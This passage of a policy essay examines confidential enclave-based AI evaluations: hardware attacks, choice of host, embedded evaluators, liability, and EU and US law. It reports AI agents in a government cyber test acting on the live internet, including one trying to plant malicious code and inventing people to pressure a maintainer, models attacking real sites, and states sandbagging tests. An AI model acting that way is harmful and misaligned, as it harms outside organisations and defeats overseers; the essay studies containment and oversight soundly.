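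It is also optimistic to assume that platforms fail independently. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD, although DDRop affected AMD less severely. If there is a 5% chance that a single technique breaks every platform, using more platforms can't reduce the chance of a false score below 5%.

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a secret into shares and gives each to a different enclave, so no platform holds a complete copy. With $n = 3t+1$ enclaves, any $t+1$ shares can rebuild the secret, but $t$ shares reveal nothing. A thief facing four enclaves would therefore have to break at least two. If each is independently breakable with a probability of 10%, the probability of this is about 5%. The enclaves replace the shares regularly, so a thief can't collect them over several years. They also vote to remove a machine when its manufacturer revokes it.

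TeeDAO's prototype shows how hard it is to achieve hardware diversity. It runs on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and a platform from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon. Xu and colleagues assume that each platform needs a different exploit, but Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for SGX and TDX depends on the same Intel-signed component. An attacker who stole a single key could therefore forge attestation reports for two of the three platforms.

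The enclaves can use multi-party computation to compute on the shares without rebuilding the secret. TeeDAO adds at most 18% to the time this takes, but multi-party computation is already slow, so the design is practical for guarding the decryption keys between tests but not for running a large model. During the test, some machine still has to hold the weights and the prompts in usable form, and an attack on that machine exposes them.

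### Models too large for one machine

Gloria Z writes that frontier models are too large for a single enclave, but Tinfoil tested a 744-billion-parameter model on eight H200 GPUs with protection on. The two claims are compatible because an enclave on the main processor can extend its protection to attached GPUs. The number of GPUs it can use depends on the service, and Google's Confidential Space allows only one.

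A machine with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of GPU memory. Tinfoil's model would fit at 8 bits per weight, where it takes up 744 gigabytes, but not at 16. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits, so it would require at least two such machines.

There is much less evidence for confidential evaluations across several machines. Neither pilot tested the clusters of enclaves that Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need. Intel plans a feature called TDX Connect to protect data moving between a virtual machine and other devices, such as accelerators, but has given no date for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Gloria Z notes that processors and GPUs can already encrypt the connection between them, so TDX Connect would improve on existing protection.

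A cluster also gives the host more machines to attack. Compromising just one could change the score and would expose that machine's part of the weights. The machine that runs the tokenizer handles every prompt as text, so it needs the strictest protection against side channels.

Until clusters are ready, an evaluator could test a compressed version of the model that fits on one machine, or let the developer run the full model on ordinary hardware, where the developer would see the prompts. For the largest models, evaluators may therefore have to choose between keeping their test secret and testing the model the public will use.

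## Who hosts the enclave and who answers for failures

The parties can reduce the risk of hardware attacks by choosing a host with no reason to carry them out. The choice of host also affects who pays for a test, who can stop it and who has to act when it goes wrong. In several evaluations in 2026, the models under test attacked outside organisations, a failure that encryption does not prevent.

### Four possible hosts

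The developer, the evaluator, a neutral organisation or a government institute could host the enclave. Only developer hosting has been tried with real secrets on both sides, in the Gemini pilots, so most of the table is a reasoned guess. The logs in the table are the host's own records of launches, shutdowns and network traffic.

| | Developer | Evaluator | Neutral non-profit or cloud | Government institute |
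|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | The evaluator or its donors | Both sides through fees, or a donor | Taxpayers |
| Who can stop a run | The developer | The evaluator | The neutral host | The institute |
| Who has physical access | The developer, or the cloud it rents from | The evaluator, or its cloud | The neutral host's data-centre staff | The institute, or its cloud |
| Who keeps the logs | The developer, so the evaluator needs a copy | The evaluator, so the developer needs a copy | The neutral host, with copies for both | The institute, with copies for both |
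| Who handles an incident | The developer's security team | The evaluator, perhaps with few security staff | The neutral host, which knows little about the test | The institute, with help from the state's cyber agency |
| Conflict that remains | It gains if a bad run ends early | It may want a striking result, and the weights are valuable | It wants repeat business from developers | It needs developers' goodwill and serves a government with its own interests |

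A host that rents its servers can switch the enclave off, but it can't open the machine or tamper with the hypervisor, because the cloud company controls both. An evaluator could therefore accept the developer as host if an unrelated cloud company owned the servers. The developer could still end a run that was going badly, but this would only lose the evaluator time, without exposing its prompts. An unrelated cloud company is hard to find, since the largest ones build AI models themselves or earn a lot from companies that do.

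A neutral non-profit would avoid that problem if it could find a source of income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the difficulty with outside evaluation is, as always, money. Developers are the obvious customers, but a host that depended on their fees would be slow to side with an evaluator against them. Each developer could instead pay a fixed sum into a common fund every year, whatever the results. This would help less if two or three companies supplied most of the fund.

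The UK's AI Security Institute has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026, so few governments could copy the British arrangement soon. A publicly funded institute doesn't depend on fees, but it still needs developers to give it access to their models, which the British institute gets under voluntary agreements. It therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of one model to keep access to the next.

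A foreign developer might also hesitate because some of the institute's staff come from British intelligence agencies and the institute works with national security bodies. An enclave would be especially useful in this case because it would let a government test a dangerous model without holding a copy. But a state is better equipped than anyone else to attack the hardware, so the developer might want someone else to host the machine.

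### Who watches the host?

A trusted outsider given the job could misuse what it learns. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, lists three problems that such a body can solve when two organisations share information. The recipient may reuse what it receives (the copy problem). The one fact it needs may come attached to others, as when a barman checks a customer's age on a driving licence that also gives their height (the bundling problem). The sender may have altered the information (the edit problem). But an overseer that solves all three knows more than the party it protects and could misuse that knowledge, which the paper calls the recursive oversight problem. Appointing a second body to watch the first only moves the problem to the second body.

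Suppose a non-profit tests models for ten developers on ordinary servers. It would hold ten sets of weights and every evaluator's prompts, so a thief could steal them all by breaking into one place. With enclaves, it would store only ciphertext, and the keys would be in memory for a few hours at a time. Bluemke and colleagues argue that this kind of technology can overcome the recursive oversight problem, because an auditor could confirm that a test ran correctly while learning only its result.

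An enclave seems to protect secrets from its host, but it does much less to limit the host's power. The host still chooses which customers to accept and whose test runs first. It can also see who is testing whose model and for how long, which may itself be sensitive. A host with physical access could use a cheap memory-bus attack to recover the secrets. Even then, it would mostly expose runs after the attack, whereas an ordinary third party can misuse everything it has ever stored.

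Bluemke and colleagues suggest spreading control across several outside bodies, such as funders and groups that protect vulnerable people, so that a sensitive model becomes available only when several of them approve. This arrangement has the drawbacks of any voting rule, and the single organisation that controls the electricity can still stop a run on its own. A second host with a spare machine would at least make it easy to repeat an interrupted test.

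### Evaluators who work inside the company

Another approach is to put the evaluator in the developer's office. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. In October, Anthropic brought in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks.

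An embedded evaluator can follow an unexpected lead, for instance by asking an engineer why a training run behaved oddly, whereas an enclave runs only the code that the parties approved beforehand. Embedded staff could also check that the company sells the model it submitted for testing. They could do this without learning the architecture, by watching the company hash the weights that serve its customers and comparing the result with the hash in the audit record.

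But this arrangement relies on promises to protect secrets. METR's staff will remember what they see, and an evaluator who typed a private benchmark into a company laptop would risk showing it to the company. Embedded evaluators with private tests would therefore still benefit from an enclave.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking.

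The commercial ties are awkward too. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and cannot hold its shares or take its funding. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition, so it may apply only to evaluators with METR's level of access. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits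 that would use their own money.

### Keeping the model contained

An enclave protects secrets from outsiders. It doesn't protect outsiders from the model inside, unless the parties also restrict the model's network connections.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) is the most detailed public account of such a failure by a government tester. In July, the institute ran cyberattack exercises 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and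 the institute has found no resulting harm.

The institute had opened the connection itself, and none of the agents broke out of its sandbox. An enclave with the same settings would therefore have produced a valid attestation.

Other failures came from mistakes in the set-up. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three in which its models had entered real organisations' systems from misconfigured third-party environments. OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, a company that runs such tests. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the model's instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault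 in one test scenario. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw.

In the misconfigured tests, one company owned the model and another supplied the environment, so each could easily assume that the other had checked the network. Each party is clearly responsible for its own secrets because it decides when to release its key, but nobody is clearly responsible for containment until the parties assign it to someone. The host seems the best choice because it can cut the connection from outside. Whoever builds the test should answer for its targets and instructions.

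In a double-blind evaluation, however, the host could see only part of such an incident. The institute discovered its incident when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An enclave's host could notice that too, but unlike the institute's staff, it couldn't then read the agent's activity to find out what the agent had done. The behaviour began on July 25 and the alert came on July 28, and the institute says that monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have caught it sooner. In an enclave, such a monitor would have to run inside, where it could stop the model and report to the host only that it had done so.

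An emergency stop can also make an incident harder to investigate. The institute ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 runs over the following hours and days. A host that fulfilled its duty to stop an enclave might destroy the evidence needed for such a review, because an enclave's memory becomes unreadable when it shuts down. To avoid this, the enclave could continuously send the host a transcript encrypted with an outside investigator's public key. The host would store the transcript without being able to read it, and the investigator would receive it only after an incident.

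Britain has mostly worked on containment and secrecy in separate projects. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, supported the work. On October 1, the institute announced that it could resume most evaluations after this first phase. These changes help contain agents, but they wouldn't hide a developer's weights from the institute or the institute's tests from a developer.

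Secrecy is the main concern of a joint research programme between the science department, the institute and the NCSC. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asked companies and researchers in January for ideas on confidential computing that resists side channels, ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved weights, and attestation that covers everything from the hardware to the components of an agent. The responses were to shape technical pilots, so this is still research, not a service evaluators can book. If the institute ever hosts double-blind tests, its new monitoring will have to work on a machine whose contents the institute can't see.

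The institute designed the July test, ran it, investigated the failure and decided when to resume. It was open about this, notifying GitHub, where the agents had been active, contacting other affected parties and planning an independent review by METR. But METR also documented the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another safety group, and is investigating Anthropic's incidents while METR staff work inside Anthropic. METR is a small nonprofit that is becoming the overseer of much of the field, and an enclave can't stop METR's staff from remembering what they have seen.

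### What the agreement must settle

Software can withhold a key or a result, but making a party pay for a failure requires a contract. Losing the weights could cost a developer far more than a non-profit evaluator owns, so the evaluator's promise to cover the whole loss would be worth little. It seems more sensible to make each party liable for what it controls, up to a limit its insurance covers. The host would then be liable for an open firewall, and the developer for a leak in its inference code. A previously unknown hardware flaw needs its own clause, because none of the parties controls the chip's design.

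Such a contract binds only its signatories. If a model attacks an outside organisation's server, the contract can't limit what that organisation may claim, but it can settle which signatory reimburses the others. It should also specify who informs the organisation and how soon, because the organisation may not know about the attack. Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion. The contract should name someone other than the host to decide when testing may resume after any incident.

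The parties may discover a fault long after the test. The SC Media commentary suggests that every evaluation should leave a receipt, so that an evaluator that finds a misconfigured harness three months later can tell a customer which runs it affected. An enclave can supply much of this receipt, since the attestation and manifest identify the software and its permitted connections. They don't cover a firewall outside the enclave, so the host should also sign a record of the firewall's settings. METR's proposed approach to incidents, as Tom's Guide describes it, also involves interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The contract has to grant investigators that access in advance, before anyone has a reason to refuse it.

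Publication needs its own terms because an output policy determines who receives a result but not whether they may talk about it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's eventual scheme ties publication rights to the level of access:

| Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|
| A narrow investigation, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio's review of one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
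| More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Employee-like access, as METR has | Similar to the level above |

Evaluators with the least access have the least freedom, which is odd because they know the fewest secrets. Anthropic says that these partnerships are at an early stage and that it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights. When a double-blind test outputs only one agreed score, the developer has little reason to ask for a veto. The contract could let the evaluator publish the score on a fixed date, along with any limits on the access it was given.

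Redactions are likely to cause disputes because the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, but readers then have to guess who is right. An arbitrator could read the passage and decide. The parties should choose the arbitrator before the test, agree on what the arbitrator may see, and set a deadline, since a ruling after the model's release may be too late to matter.

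Either owner can delay a test by withholding its key. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute can't legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident afterwards that testing would continue, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent its access is (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

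A delay of 17 days matters little for a model already on sale, but could use up all the time for testing before a release. A contract can set a deadline for each side to release its key and let the other announce a missed deadline. If the host stops a run, it should have to give a written reason and repeat the test within a set time. A company that signed such terms could still refuse, but its refusal would be public.

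## Legal powers and national borders

A law can make it illegal for a developer to refuse a test, whereas a contract can make refusal embarrassing. This difference affects how the parties set up an enclave, because the rule for releasing keys gives each owner of a secret a veto. Developers agree to voluntary tests largely because they have that veto. When a regulator has a legal right to test the model, either someone else needs a way to obtain the key, or the developer has to face a penalty for withholding it.

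### Tests that need everyone's consent

The US government tests AI models under agreements with their developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. All five major American labs take part, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the center has no permanent legal standing.

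An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary government review 30 days before a model's release. The order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency administers the benchmarks, which are classified. A double-blind test seems well suited to this review, since the developer isn't allowed to see the questions and the agency doesn't need to keep a copy of an unreleased model. However, outsiders can't tell whether the review uses enclaves. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

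In March 2026, NIST's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study the use of PySyft for evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't mention enclaves and puts no duty on developers. Its examples are effects on the workforce and productivity, so the first projects may be less sensitive than tests of cyberattacks.

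A party outside the test can also cause consent to fail. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, though it held no key and had no vote. The administration has since dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. An enclave would have made no difference, because the developers would have withheld their keys.

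### What replaces the developer's consent

In a voluntary test, the developer releases its key if the attestation passes the technical checks and the developer consents to the run. Under a legal power, the rule could become

$$\text{release}_{\text{developer}} = \text{checks} \wedge (\text{consent} \vee \text{order})$$

where "order" is a signed decision from an authority with the legal right to test the model. The order replaces the consent but not the checks, so the weights still go only to a genuine enclave running a known program.

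The order has to identify that program by its measurement. If the developer alone decided which measurements to accept, it could reject every program and so keep its veto. The developer should still be able to argue that a program is unsafe, but somebody else has to decide.

A regulator can enforce such an order in two ways. It can leave the key with the developer and fine the developer for withholding it. This needs no new infrastructure, but it works only if the fine exceeds what the developer expects to lose from the test. Alternatively, a custodian can hold a copy of the key and release it when ordered. That works even if the developer would rather pay a fine or has gone bankrupt. But a custodian holding every developer's keys is an obvious target for thieves, and would be safer if it held only one share of each key. The developer could also defeat this arrangement by depositing the key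 to the wrong model or deleting the encrypted weights.

The European and Illinois laws both take the first approach.

### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. The Commission's *Article 92* allows this either to check compliance when the information the Commission has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. A request for access must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for refusing. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover. It reports that the full powers begin in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

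Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) are much more specific. The Commission can ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also set a minimum speed, and the developer may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

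Under one provision, the Commission can protect its secrets by requiring the developer to disable any logging that would record its access to the model. As with zero data retention, the Commission would have to take the developer's word that logging was off unless the test ran in an enclave.

Neither text mentions enclaves. A developer could offer to run the test in one, but the Commission decides how it gets access. An enclave that released only a score would not be enough if the Commission had asked to modify the model's state, and a slow enclave might count as an impediment. The Commission has its own reason to consider the offer. The AI Act obliges it to protect the trade secrets it obtains, including source code (Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*), and an enclave would let it test the model without holding weights that could leak from its computers.

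The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that has recently worked inside a developer's offices might therefore have trouble qualifying. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

Keeping the test secret becomes harder if the Commission wants to impose a fine. It first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. On request, the developer also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts engaged by the developer can normally read the file without redactions, but they may not pass it on. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances and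 doesn't have to share its internal documents, although it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

Experts working for the developer could therefore gain access to a private benchmark. This seems fair, because a company shouldn't have to pay a fine over a test that nobody on its side can examine. But evaluators should expect to retire any prompts that become evidence.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

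In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. From January 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

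Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, so many of these audits may have no use for an enclave. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may forbid notes or copies. The bill's list of security measures is open-ended, so a developer could probably add an enclave to it. The audit provisions don't give the auditor matching protection, so an auditor with a private benchmark would have to negotiate for it.

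The developer pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the results. It also receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state, so the regulator may know less than the auditor. A signed result from an enclave could help if the developer left it unredacted. It would contain a score and some hashes, which reveal much less than the rest of the report.

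Illinois caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's 3% would be $15 million for a developer that only just reaches the revenue threshold and $1.5 billion for one with $50 billion in revenue, while the Illinois maximum would be the same for both. A large developer could choose to pay the Illinois penalty to keep its secrets, though it would also face the publicity.

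From January 2029, California will require anyone who audits the controls a developer needs to comply with state law to join a public registry (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). The text doesn't mention enclaves, but two of its requirements would affect an auditor who used one. The audit report must describe material gaps in the auditor's access, so an auditor who saw only a total score would have to disclose that. The auditor must also keep the documentation behind its results for at least 10 years. An enclave deletes everything when it shuts down, so the auditor would have to save the attestation, the manifest and the signed result, and probably an encrypted transcript. It should also save the manufacturer's certificates, which may be hard to find 10 years later.

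A second California law sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations. The state must certify them by January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

### Secure environments that European law already defines

European law has a closer model for an enclave's rules, called a secure processing environment. Researchers use these environments to study medical records under the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025, and the rules for studying large online platforms under the Digital Services Act also allow them.

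| | Medical records | Platform data |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | A national health data access body issues a permit | The digital regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base approves the researcher |
| Who runs the environment | The access body provides it or arranges it | The terms of access decide |
| What may leave | Only non-personal data, after the access body has reviewed the download | What the terms of access allow; researchers must publish their results free of charge |

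Most of the health rules don't apply until 2029, but Finland has had a similar system for several years. Its permit authority, Findata, decides who may use health records and runs an environment where researchers can analyse them.

In both systems, the owner of the data can't veto access. A hospital, for example, can't refuse because it dislikes the research question. The platform rules still allow limited objections. A platform has 15 days to ask for a change to a request, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets. It must then propose another way to answer the request. An AI law could copy this procedure. A developer who objected to handing over its weights would have to offer an alternative, such as access through an enclave, and the regulator would decide whether that was enough.

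The EU's model of a secure processing environment doesn't fit a double-blind test perfectly. The Data Governance Act defines such an environment as one whose operator can determine and supervise all the processing, including what users display, store and export. An enclave's host can't see the processing. To meet a definition like this, the parties would have to build the supervision into the attested program or have an approved official check the outputs. The European environments were also designed to protect the data from the researcher, and they do little to hide the researcher's questions from the operator.

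### Whose government can reach the machine?

A cloud company must obey the courts of both its home country and the country where its servers are located. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must produce data they control in response to a valid order, even if the data are stored abroad. If a European evaluator rents an enclave in Frankfurt from an American company, an American court could therefore order the company to produce the evaluator's data.

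Encryption in use greatly reduces what such an order can obtain. The company can hand over ciphertext, which is useless without the keys, and records showing who rented the machine and for how long. But the government has other options:

- It can order whoever holds the keys to produce them. A developer with an office in the country is within reach even if the enclave isn't.
- It can seize the machine or have it switched off.
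- It can approach the service that verifies attestations, if the cloud company runs it.
- It can try to compel the host and the chip's manufacturer to collude, since Google, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all subject to American law.

It is unclear whether a court would order a manufacturer to forge an attestation. In 2016, the FBI sought an order forcing Apple to write software to help unlock an attacker's phone, then got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. A foreign intelligence service that supplies test prompts probably has to consider the risk of court-ordered forgery, though a commercial evaluator can reasonably ignore it.

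Laws about the location of data still apply to an enclave. If a test contains real medical records, for example, European privacy law restricts sending them abroad even in encrypted form. Classified prompts are more restricted, because they generally have to stay on machines that the government has approved. If two countries bring classified prompts, they may have no machine on which they can lawfully run the test together.

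Export controls can restrict a developer from running its model in a foreign enclave. In January 2025, the US extended its controls from chips to some model weights, but in May it said that it wouldn't enforce the new rule. A later administration could revive controls on weights. American export rules generally exempt unclassified software sent abroad with end-to-end encryption, provided that no third party has the means to decrypt it. This exemption covers sending encrypted weights to a foreign enclave, but it's less clear whether it covers running the model there, when the processor decrypts the weights. The rules can also treat knowingly handing over a decryption key as equivalent to handing over the data it decrypts. A developer would want a lawyer's opinion, or a licence, before releasing its key to a machine abroad.

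It is simpler to keep the enclave in the developer's country and let foreign evaluators connect to it. The weights then stay in that country, although the evaluators' prompts still cross the border.

Enclaves could in turn make export controls easier to enforce. Ansari points out that the controls on chips depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through a third country, but don't provide a way to do either. A certificate tying a processor to a guarded building would help with chips whose owners cooperate, but it wouldn't locate the others.

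### Four ways to arrange a test

The table applies these considerations to four kinds of test. The settings are suggestions, and none of the laws above requires them.

| | Voluntary benchmark | Paid statutory audit | Regulator's inspection | Joint test by two countries' institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Developer and evaluator, each with a veto | Auditor, after hearing the developer's objections | Regulator, by written order | Developer and both institutes |
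| Key holder | Each owner keeps its own key | Developer keeps the weights' key but must release it by a deadline; auditor keeps the test's key | A custodian has a copy of the weights' key; regulator keeps the test's key | Developer keeps the weights' key; each institute keeps the key to its own prompts |
| Host | A neutral non-profit or cloud company | A neutral host, which the auditor pays out of its fee | Regulator or its contractor | One institute, while the other's staff watch the machine |
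| Output recipient | Evaluator gets each result; developer gets a rounded total | Auditor gets the replies; developer and regulator get a signed report | Regulator gets what the order lists; developer gets the findings | Each institute gets the replies to its own prompts; all three get a summary |
| Log keeper | Both owners | Auditor, with a hash for the regulator | Regulator, with a sealed copy for the courts | Both institutes, which compare hashes |

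In the paid audit, the developer must take part but chooses and pays its auditor, so the greater danger is an auditor who is too lenient. The regulator should therefore receive a hash of each record directly from the enclave. If the developer redacts the report heavily, the regulator can then demand the full record and check it against the hash. A custodian seems unnecessary for a routine yearly audit, since a missed deadline would appear in the auditor's report and could lead to a penalty.

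Storing a copy of the key elsewhere seems worthwhile only for an inspection, when the developer may be under suspicion and have the most to hide. The custodian of that copy should be independent of the regulator, so that a regulator who exceeded its powers couldn't take the weights. Before releasing the key, the custodian would check that the inspection order was valid and that the enclave was running the program named in the order. The developer would have a few days to ask a court to stop the release. EU law has no such custodian, so for now the Commission would have to rely on fines.

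Suppose the British and Singaporean institutes want to jointly test an American developer's model. Using a machine in Britain would put the weights outside the United States and the Singaporean prompts within reach of British courts. Using one in the United States would put both institutes' prompts within reach of American courts. The three parties might settle on Britain if the developer already sells the model there and can get a licence. The institutes should then run their tests one after the other, with a fresh launch each time, so that neither's program is in memory with the other's prompts. The hash of the weights would show that both had tested the same model. The US government could still block the test by pressuring the developer, so the institutes would be wise to get the government's agreement first.

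### When neither side accepts the other's chips

All four arrangements assume that all parties trust the same chips, but rival states may not. If China and the United States agreed to test each other's models for dangerous abilities, neither would decrypt its weights on the other's hardware or trust an attestation from a chip whose signing key the other might have copied.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that both states could trust. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with a second processor, which sits between the chip and the rest of the world. This "guarantee processor" can read what goes in and out of the chip, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including its signing key, and could also permanently disable the chip. The designs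 would be open to everyone, and the states would monitor the supply chain.

Such a device could certify that a model had scored below an agreed level on a test of dangerous abilities, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run once the model passed that level. The chip's owner or a quorum of states could set the rules, depending on the agreement.

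Petrie and colleagues suggest that every device could be kept secure by making chips stop working unless they install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A rival state may find this the hardest part to accept. If updates needed both states' approval, either could shut down the other's data centres by withholding approval for three months. If each state approved its own updates, it could use one to remove the rules. A longer interval would give diplomats more time to settle a dispute, but would leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

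The hardware is also years away. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. He cites an estimate that the more advanced ones would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Counted from April 2026, the date of his paper, wide deployment would come between late 2031 and 2034. He adds that these mechanisms are feasible only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which may not be the case for much longer.

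In the meantime, the states could use ordinary chips that neither had much chance to prepare. Their inspectors could buy a batch on the open market, open some at random and choose the test machine from the rest. If a fraction $f$ of the batch has been altered and the inspectors open $s$ chips, their chance of opening at least one altered chip is roughly

$$1-(1-f)^s$$

If one in ten chips had been altered, inspectors who opened 22 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If one in a hundred had been altered, they would need to open about 230 for the same chance, but the chip they picked for the test would then have only a 1% chance of being altered. Inspectors must also be able to detect the change when they open a chip, which is doubtful if a state has hidden a weakness in the design of every chip. The method therefore works better against tampering with a few chips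 than against a dishonest manufacturer.

Even a chip that both sides trusted could only test the models that states declare. A state could submit a weak model and train a stronger one elsewhere. Ansari describes ways to look for undeclared data centres, including infrared imaging and electricity records. Electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and he found no published study of how often such detection raises a false alarm. Software that classifies workloads has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise its workloads.

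A state could also train its declared model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues think their devices might be able to verify that no such training took place, but that this would be very difficult without exposing how the state trains its models. Rival states might first rehearse with a public model and public questions, as in the 2024 pilot, to learn whether their inspectors could agree on a machine before either state risked any secrets.
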